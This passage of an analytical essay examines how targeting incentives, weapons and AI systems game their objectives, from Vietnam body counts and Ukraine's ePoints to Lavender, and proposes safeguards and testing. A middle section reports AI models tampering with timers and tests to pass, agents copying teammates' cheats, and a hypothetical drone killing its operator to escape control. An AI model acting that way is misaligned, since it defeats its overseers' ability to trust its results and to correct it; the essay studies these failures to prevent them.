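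The best-known example is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division fought in the crowded Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 claimed deaths. The Army explained that helicopters and artillery had killed many fighters at night or at a distance, and that many guerrillas carried no weapon. But an internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation might have caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties.

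Heavy firepower in such a populated area would have killed civilians under any measure, so we can't tell from these figures how many deaths the body count itself caused. Even so, if a training signal adds a point for every body that a report labels as enemy, a system can earn points by killing farmers whenever the reports mislabel them, without falsifying anything itself.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

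Ukraine rewards its units more directly, through the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints. A unit earns points for each Russian soldier it kills or badly wounds and each piece of equipment it damages or destroys. Units can spend the points in a government online shop on more drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check the footage.

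The government now keeps the values secret, but officials had earlier given examples to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) and Janes:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Russian soldier killed or wounded | 12 (previously 6, and before that 2) |
| Drone operator killed | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 |
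| Tank immobilised | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |

The table sets explicit exchange rates between targets. Destroying a tank earned as much as killing nearly seven soldiers when a soldier was worth 6 points, and just over three when a soldier was worth 12. Ministers change these rates as the war changes. On 4 December 2026, the defence ministry raised the reward for shooting down jet-powered attack drones to five times the reward for ordinary ones (Laichter 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*). None of the published values deducts points for harming civilians.

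More than 400 units take part in the scheme, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) reports that the ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. A hit means only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived.

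Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC that when the government changes the point values, "we can see how motivation changes". The Guardian reports that competing teams caused 18,000 Russian casualties in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, partly because the government had doubled the points for hitting infantry. That change can't explain the whole increase, because the number of competing units had also grown from 95 in August to 400, and Russia was sending more small groups of infantry forward.

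### How units gamed the points

The best-documented case is from December 2024, when one brigade's reported results overtook those of Ukraine's most successful drone units. Neighbouring units doubted the figures, and the journalist Yurii Butusov investigated.

Butusov's *Destruction rating* found that the brigade had been very effective, but that its records counted some dead soldiers several times. They also listed two four-man assault groups as killed when the video showed otherwise, and an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Checks in Kyiv had weakened that month during a dispute over who controlled the distribution of drones. Officials deducted 300 points, tightened the checks and let neighbouring units see each other's reports.

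Other complaints are about what units do to earn points. A soldier the BBC calls Dymytro said that units spent too much time claiming one another's hits, and would attack an already disabled vehicle to earn more points. A second strike can be useful, since the enemy may recover and repair a disabled tank, but units earn points for it either way. In dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*, a commenter who identified as a soldier wrote that everyone flew to the same target once reconnaissance had found it, and that friendly drones had collided. Other commenters wrote that units now shared less information. Nobody has verified these comments.

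dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints* reports criticism from Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a Ukrainian military charity. He argues that units earn no points for keeping the city of Pokrovsk from being surrounded, and that they now take their priorities from the points table instead of the commander. This is the problem of missing features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. The government has since closed some of these gaps by adding points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuation, but not for holding a city.

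Officials defend the scheme as a way to send equipment to the units that use it best and to learn which weapons work. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* describes it as "clear incentives, fair rewards". *Ready Soldier One* (2025), written by two US military lawyers for the Lieber Institute, adds that compulsory video could deter unlawful attacks and help investigators. It concedes that a unit might withhold footage of a questionable strike, or attack on incomplete intelligence to earn points.

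Commanders can also override the points. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone regiment, told the Guardian that units sometimes have orders to destroy low-scoring targets. Another commander said that competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. A weapon whose only objective was the points table would have no such orders to follow.

The footage is also used to train target-recognition models. Averre reports that a Ukrainian training platform holds about five million labelled battlefield images, most of them from Delta, the military software to which soldiers upload footage of their strikes. If units mainly upload successes, the training data will contain few of the mistakes that would be most useful for training a model.

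### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army disputes most of what anonymous officers have told journalists about its software in Gaza. In April 2024 two linked Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that a system called Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) relayed the claim that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, but could not verify the sources. Another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), proposes buildings as targets.

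+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* summarises the accounts of six intelligence officers, who described spending about 20 seconds on each strike although they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Many checked only that the target was a man. Longreads (2024) quotes the original article's report that officers did not have to examine why the machine had chosen someone.

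One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would remove only the women.

The officers also described large allowances for civilian deaths. One said that a strike on a low-ranking target was allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The reported allowance for a single senior commander was in the hundreds.

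Superiors pressed for more targets. In the original Lavender article, an officer recalled that on days without enough highly rated targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. In +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a source said a senior officer's stated goal was to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible". The same source said officers often saved time by relying on a rough phone location instead of finding a more precise one.

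The same investigation describes people gaming a legal category. A source said staff had to look for high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", which would justify destroying the whole building. Several sources said the real purpose was to pressure civilians. If they are right, each file named a military target as required, but that requirement no longer limited what the army bombed.

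The IDF (2024) rejects these accounts. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence, and Habsora as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to study. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each target independently, another officer must approve it, and a commander must weigh the expected harm from each strike. In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

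The rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because an army can require an independent examination that its staff perform in 20 seconds. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had given mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The army told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 but remained lawful. Such a limit could likewise determine who may approve a strike, as American casualty cutoffs did, without formally replacing the judgment of whether the strike is proportionate.

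No outside body has published an audit of Lavender, so the 10% figure rests on the officers' testimony. The officers described people who wanted more targets and lowered the standard until the software supplied them. Their accounts don't show the software searching for ways to raise its own score. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross says that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers are.

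### EURISKO's fleets

Computer programs have exploited the rules of war games since at least 1981, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a fixed budget. His program, EURISKO, had designed fleets, simulated battles between them and revised the designs. Its entry was a swarm of small ships that could hardly move but carried many weapons. It won the tournament, although other players thought it looked absurd.

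The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but EURISKO won again after finding that a fleet could destroy its own damaged ships to stop them from slowing the others down. The organisers then warned that they would end the tournament if EURISKO won a third time, and Lenat withdrew.

Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results and guided its search, and he estimated that the program deserved about 40% of the credit for the first victory. Its fleets broke no rules, and winning was the stated aim. They violated only the designers' unwritten expectation that a good fleet would resemble a plausible navy. A real military swarm scored on the average condition of its drones could raise its score in the same way, by crashing the damaged ones.

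A clearer case of gaming happened inside EURISKO, which rated its rules of thumb by how useful they had been. One rule got a very high rating by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful rules.

### Simulated and real dogfights

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It had learned by trial and error over billions of simulated steps.

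The program often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. Air Force training rules prohibit head-on gun attacks and require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, because of the risk of collision. The contest did not enforce those rules, so the program's attacks broke no rule of the simulator. It also received exact data on the opponent's position, which a pilot has to judge by eye and from instruments.

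Whether this was gaming depends on what the rule is for. The rule keeps pilots alive in training, and an uncrewed aircraft in a real war might reasonably take the shot. But the program did not distinguish between the two cases, because its score penalized collisions but not near collisions.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft, where engineers had to take the training rules into account. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, some of which included dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. DARPA said that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who had won. In its public account, DARPA describes no case of a program getting around a limit to win. This is mildly reassuring about flight safety, which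 sensors can measure well, but the tests did not involve civilians or any judgment of proportionality.

### The drone that killed its operator

The most famous example of a weapon gaming its objective never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator withheld permission to fire. After being trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

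News outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how a badly designed score could reward disabling human control, but it is not evidence that this has happened in any system.

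### Reward hacking in current AI systems

The best measurements of specification gaming come from programming, because tests can score the work automatically and researchers can read the code afterwards. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model since replaced by much stronger ones, cheated in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could usually see how the research tasks were scored. In one of them, it had to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the timer.

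Later that year Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version. The rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where honest work can usually succeed.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a similar design to study groups. Across 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions prohibited the only way to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' work.

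| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and models differed widely. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% for a related model, gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study that Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

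Agents also cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this. A targeting system given the casualty cutoff as its test for approval would be in a similar position, since it would have the exact number it had to satisfy.

Agents sometimes kept cheating on later problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Warnings also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning,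 and 2 after a second warning.

These results apply most directly to decision-support systems in which language models read earlier strike files. If one file passed review because someone had split a compound into three targets, other agents might treat the approval as permission to do the same. A drone whose software only recognises vehicles could not learn to cheat this way, because it has no reports from other agents to read. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

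A coding agent can often edit the test or the timer. A weapon's designers can prevent such tampering by making its casualty tables impossible for it to edit, but a planner that chooses among strikes can still exploit an error in those tables.

### Fielded weapons

No public record appears to show a fielded autonomous weapon gaming its objective. The Ukrainian and Russian drone attacks described earlier do not qualify.

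That absence is weak evidence of safety. Few such weapons are in use, and many follow fixed rules rather than searching widely for a better score. Armed forces also rarely publish a weapon's objective or logs, and without both, an outsider could not tell gaming from a sensor fault, a bad order or an ordinary misidentification. If the weapon exploited an error in its casualty estimate, its records would show a successful strike within the casualty limit, and only a separate count of the dead could reveal the problem.

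## Can better design prevent the gaming?

Some of the gaps an optimiser could exploit come from how its objective is written, and engineers can close these by rewriting it. Others come from wrong information, such as a database that lists a block of flats as offices. A rewritten objective would still rely on that database, so most of the proposed remedies help with some gaps and leave others open.

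### Constraints in place of penalties

A valuable enough target can outweigh any penalty for civilian harm, but a constraint rules out a plan no matter how valuable the target is. Engineers can use a constraint for anything people have already decided must not happen, such as an attack within a set distance of a listed hospital.

In the earlier comparison of three plans for attacking a depot, the program chose badly when it used only a hard limit or only a low penalty. With both, it chooses the plan with 4 casualties, because the limit removes the plan with 11 and the penalty then favours the plan with 4 over the one with 10.

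Constraints can also deal with attacks that staff split into smaller ones. If the cutoff of 15 applied to the running total for a compound, the second of three strikes with estimates of 10 each would need a senior officer's approval. Requiring the weapon to take a fresh look before every attack, however low the estimate, would remove the reward for not looking.

Engineers who train a policy by trial and error often require it to meet a constraint only on average. A policy could then satisfy a limit of 10 casualties per strike and still carry out a strike with 82, if nine other strikes had 2 each. A separate program that checks every strike, like Arkin's governor, avoids this problem. But it still relies on an estimate of casualties, so it would not catch the mislabelled flats.

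### Margins that grow with uncertainty

Engineers can demand more room for error when an estimate is less certain. A simple version adds two standard errors, written *s*(*x*), to the casualty estimate before comparing it with the cutoff:

**Ĉ(*x*) + 2*s*(*x*) ≤ *k***

With a cutoff of 15 and a standard error of 5, a plan passes only if its estimate is 5 or less. With a standard error of 1, a plan with an estimate of 13 passes.

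The margin works well against selection error. In the earlier example, a planner picks the lowest of 20 casualty estimates for plans that would each cause 20 casualties. The margin cuts the chance that at least one plan passes from 97% to about 3%. With 100 plans, the chance rises to 13%, so the margin should also depend on how many plans the machine compares.

A margin also creates an incentive for the machine to gather more information when a plan is rejected, because a smaller standard error may bring the plan within the limit. It creates no such incentive when the plan already passes.

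The main weakness is that the standard error, which someone has to supply, can also be wrong. A planner will favour plans with understated uncertainty as well as those with understated casualties. The mislabelled flats would probably still pass, because the database contains no sign that their label is wrong. The margin also blocks some acceptable strikes. If the only way to hit a rocket launcher before it moves would cause 8 casualties, the rule would reject that attack about 73% of the time.

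### A second estimate of the chosen plan

Another remedy is to assess the chosen plan again from scratch. In the same example, the planner's lowest estimate averages 10.7. If another team assesses that plan with fresh data, its estimate averages 20, because the error that made the first figure low doesn't carry over. This requires one extra estimate per strike, no matter how many plans the planner compared.

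Staff must use the second figure alone, because averaging it with the first gives about 15.3, which leaves half the error in place. A failed check must also stop the planner from trying its next plan, since one of the 20 may pass both estimates by luck. The table shows the chance that a strike goes ahead under each rule, with a cutoff of 15 and a standard error of 5.

| Rule | If every plan would cause 20 casualties | If every plan would cause 8 casualties |
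|---|---|---|
| One estimate per plan | 97% | Over 99% |
| One estimate per plan, with a margin of two standard errors | 3% | Over 99% |
| Second estimate of the chosen plan | 15% | 92% |
| Second estimate, with the planner free to try its other plans | 40% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that all the errors are independent. If both teams use a population table that treats the flats as offices, both will estimate zero, and their agreement will make the wrong estimate look more reliable. The second team needs a different source of information about who is there, such as recent video of people coming and going, or someone who knows the neighbourhood. The second estimate can then catch a wrong label, which a constraint or a margin cannot do.

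### Settling for an acceptable plan

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing planner might examine plans in random order and take the first one within the casualty limit. This hardly helps in the example, because the planner examines about six plans on average to find one that passes, and that plan would still cause 20 casualties. Limiting the search helps more, because a planner that may examine only three plans has a 40% chance of finding one that passes.

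Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more careful kind of optimizer called a quantilizer. It starts from the plans people would ordinarily produce, ranks them by score and picks one at random from a top share, such as the best 10%. With a 10% share, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under ordinary planning, so the expected harm can be at most ten times as high, even if the score is badly wrong. A smaller share allows higher-scoring plans but weakens that guarantee.

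In the earlier example of 100 depots, two of them beside wrongly labelled flats, a quantilizer that draws at random from the top ten picks one of those two 20% of the time. That is worse than drawing from all 100 but much better than always taking the best score. Engineers would have to make the software draw first and check the estimate against the cutoff afterwards. If it first discards every depot whose estimate is over the cutoff, only the two beside the flats remain, and any draw picks one of them. Drawing first means accepting that 80% of draws end without a strike.

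A quantilizer also reproduces the harm in the ordinary plans it draws on. If a headquarters habitually ignores stored explosives, so will a quantilizer based on its plans. The law also requires attackers to minimise civilian harm where feasible, and a random choice may pass over a less harmful plan. Engineers could let the machine randomise only among the plans with the fewest expected casualties, but it would then be searching for the lowest estimates again.

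### Refusing to act

A weapon can also be designed not to attack when its information is old or its surroundings are unfamiliar. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes a version of this rule in American policy, under which a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time its commander intended must break off or seek an operator's input. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites a much older example, a 1907 treaty that required naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

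A limit on the age of information has to apply to the right information. At Minab, a limit on the age of the judgment that the compound was military might have made someone check it again. Limiting only the age of satellite images might have changed nothing, because a site can have a new image and still have an old label.

To detect unfamiliar surroundings, software can compare sensor data with its training data. Such a check could have detected the new camera angle when the experimental Air Force program misread overhead images. It would not catch errors in familiar scenes, such as mistaking a water truck for a launcher. An enemy could also make a target look unfamiliar to stop the attack.

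Engineers should keep the refusal rule outside the part of the system they train. If a policy earns reward only for completed strikes, it may learn to avoid whatever triggers a refusal.

Refusing to fire isn't always the safe choice for a defensive weapon. In 1991, a US Army Patriot air defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the failure to a computer that lost precision after running for too long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system that long without a restart. A warning after a set number of hours would have helped, but an automatic shutdown might have left the soldiers just as exposed.

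### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC would restrict the situations in which a weapon may select targets. It proposes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and a ban on use where civilians are present. People would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

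The ICRC supports these limits for legal reasons, since it wants commanders to be able to judge every possible strike in advance. The limits also leave an optimiser with less to exploit.

| Limit | How it reduces gaming | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | The machine need not infer how people are using an object | Decoys, or a real tank beside a house |
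| Small area | Fewer wrong labels to find and fewer plans to compare | Errors inside the area |
| Short duration | Less time for information to go out of date | Sudden changes |
| Few engagements | An error can repeat only a few times | The harm from each strike |
| No civilians present | The casualty estimate matters much less | Civilians nobody knew about |

The ICRC illustrates the first limit by comparing a weapon that looks for a type of enemy submarine with one that looks for ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger the second.

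The ICRC's reading of proportionality would also restrict inflated claims of military advantage. Strikes on several radars may be judged in light of a larger attack on their air-defence system, but unrelated strikes must each be justified separately. A program could not then credit every strike in a region with the capture of the same town. Engineers would still have to divide the credit among related strikes.

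Excluding civilians is the most powerful of these limits, but it depends on knowing where they are. The American forces that bombed the houses in Tokhar believed no civilians were in them.

### Radars at sea, and what an army would lose

Suppose a weapon may attack only one type of enemy naval radar, in a patch of open sea, for one hour. It has no flats to mislabel or population table to exploit, and the signal that triggers the attack is also strong evidence that the target is military. If the weapon tries to destroy as many of these radars as possible, it is doing roughly what the navy wants. It could still hit a decoy, or a ship from another country with the same equipment, but searching through more strategies would give it few new ways to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

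In 1979 the United States fielded a weapon of this kind called CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo. CNAS considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects underwater and friendly submarines would have known to avoid the minefields.

The LOCAAS, an American weapon for attacking missile launchers on land, could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check its targets, but it would have added to the cost and given the enemy another weakness to attack.

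The Red Cross limits would rule out much more, including attacks on soldiers, borrowed trucks and almost any target in a town, which make up much of what drones attack in Ukraine. They would also have prohibited the Ukrainian quadcopters set to destroy anything in an area and the Russian drone sent against propane tanks. Armies most want autonomy where jamming cuts the link to the operator, and near a front line those places often contain both soldiers and civilians.

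Governments have not settled how far existing law imposes such limits. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) found broad agreement that users must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects, but disagreement over whether a "specific military objective" can be a whole class of targets.

### Human approval and the Patriot

A person who approves each strike could in principle catch any of these errors, including ones that nobody wrote a rule for. But automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, makes the approver less likely to notice the errors.

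The best-known military example is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, and killed three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Army had prepared its crews to trust the system, through guidance that made automatic engagement the default and training that relied on rote drills. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that left the decision to a person, who approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified.

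Adding human control did not immediately solve the problem. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in charge. It quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, as saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The crews also had to pick out a few missiles among many aircraft. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the war included nine missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had wrongly flagged only one sortie in a thousand, crews would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real attacks.

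Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. Both explanations can be right, since even a sceptical crew can't correct an error that the display hides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is in the field.

### Experiments on automation bias

Recent experiments suggest that soldiers don't automatically defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

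In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Cadets were more likely to change their answer when told that the source had been extensively tested.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations reduced this distrust and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

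In a third study, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference, apparently because the cadets trusted their own eyes.

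These results are encouraging, but approving a strike file is a harder test. The American and Australian cadets could see the aircraft or the stranger, whereas an approver may see only what the software has put in the file. The West Point participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them less likely to defer to it. Targeting cells could have approvers do the same.

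The West Point experiment didn't test cases where people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. Such cases are closer to what reportedly happened before the strike in Minab, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

### Speed and volume

The experiments involved about a dozen decisions per person, but a targeting cell may have to make hundreds in a day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that a 20-person team using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the total number of targets stayed the same, each person would handle 100 times as many.

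No public study seems to measure how the review of strikes changes with this workload. The closest evidence comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless.

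*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

A more accurate system can lead people to rely on it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. They also doubt reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each of Lavender's targets, and think the level of confidence commanders accepted mattered more. If so, giving officers more time would not have corrected a confidence threshold that was set too low.

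The information approvers see matters, as does the time they have to review it. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a commander who sees only one "best" target is no longer choosing, and proposes making systems show alternatives and uncertainty even if this takes longer. This would help with selection error, because an approver who saw all 20 estimates would notice that most were near 20 casualties and might ask why the chosen one was about 11.

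If approvers can't realistically disagree with the software, their approval mostly determines who gets the blame. Devitt (2022) warns that armed forces may push operators into following an algorithm and then hold them responsible for its mistakes, while the people who built and deployed it escape scrutiny.

### People under stress also err

Supporters of automation reply that people also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. CNAS adds that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes.

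Planners can also struggle when they aren't under fire. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an experiment that gave people and AI tools the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents before a wargame. The people often felt overwhelmed, and forgot or misremembered the material when they needed it.

This is a good argument against relying on human approval alone, but it doesn't show that the machine should decide alone. Designers could require both to approve a target. If a person and a machine each approve 10% of unlawful targets, and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But if each also rejects 10% of lawful targets, together they reject 19%. This rule could have saved the airliner in 1988, because Aegis had the correct information. It would probably not have saved the school in Minab if the officer and the software had relied on the same outdated file.

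## What can testing and legal review show?

Commanders, like the West Point cadets, have reason to give more weight to a machine that has passed extensive tests. But most tests check whether a system meets its specification, and a system that games its objective may meet that specification perfectly.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing however the armed forces buy the weapon. Testers must assess how the weapon performs against an enemy who adapts, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include specification gaming. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. These rules may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego's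 office (2026) warned that the order could compress testing.

The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" is broad enough to cover gaming, because it includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that met its casualty limit only because a building was mislabeled could therefore count as one, if someone discovered the true toll. The directive gives testers no method for discovering it. It sets no maximum failure rate, only a standard of "acceptable levels" of risk.

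The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives more detailed rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Developers train and tune a model on some data and share a second set with the testers. The testers keep a third set secret so that developers can't tune the model to pass. This set includes unfamiliar examples and some erroneous inputs. The manual also requires a plan for monitoring the system in service, and testers must support ways to disengage it or return to an earlier version if it misbehaves.

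However, the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It therefore leaves out the trained policies that could exploit the widest range of gaps in a targeting objective, and the language models that might write proportionality assessments. The manual says it will be updated when test procedures for these methods mature. The directive still applies to weapons that use them, but the people testing those weapons have no equivalent set of detailed procedures.

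The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) give advice on testing systems while engineers are still working on them. The autonomous systems guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and that nobody knows how black-box software will perform in untested scenarios. It recommends methods including adversarial testing and an automated search for outliers. It does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as software that only proposes targets.

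### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of each project. They must also gather evidence throughout a system's life that it is safe and reliable, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher.

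This approach has an advantage over a single pass mark, because a logistics program and a weapon need very different evidence. But it largely lets the people running each project choose the tests. If they accept the casualty estimate as the measure of harm, a system that exploits errors in the estimate can still look dependable.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. Sweden uses a delegation that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when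 a military department acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review process. They rarely publish the results, which may contain classified performance data and confidential legal advice, and the treaty doesn't require them to. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell what evidence the lawyers saw or whether they asked how the software had been trained.

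Legal reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its user can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use. For a rifle or an ordinary bomb, they can leave proportionality to the commander who orders each attack. If a weapon estimates civilian harm and chooses its own targets, they also need to know how well it does both, so their review depends heavily on the engineers' tests.

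A legal review covers only the version of the weapon that the lawyers examined. If the weapon continues to learn in service, its behaviour may drift away from what they approved. The Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons as well as new ones, but the treaty doesn't define how large a change must be to require a review. Updating a population table might seem too minor to need one, but it could change which strikes fall within the casualty limit.

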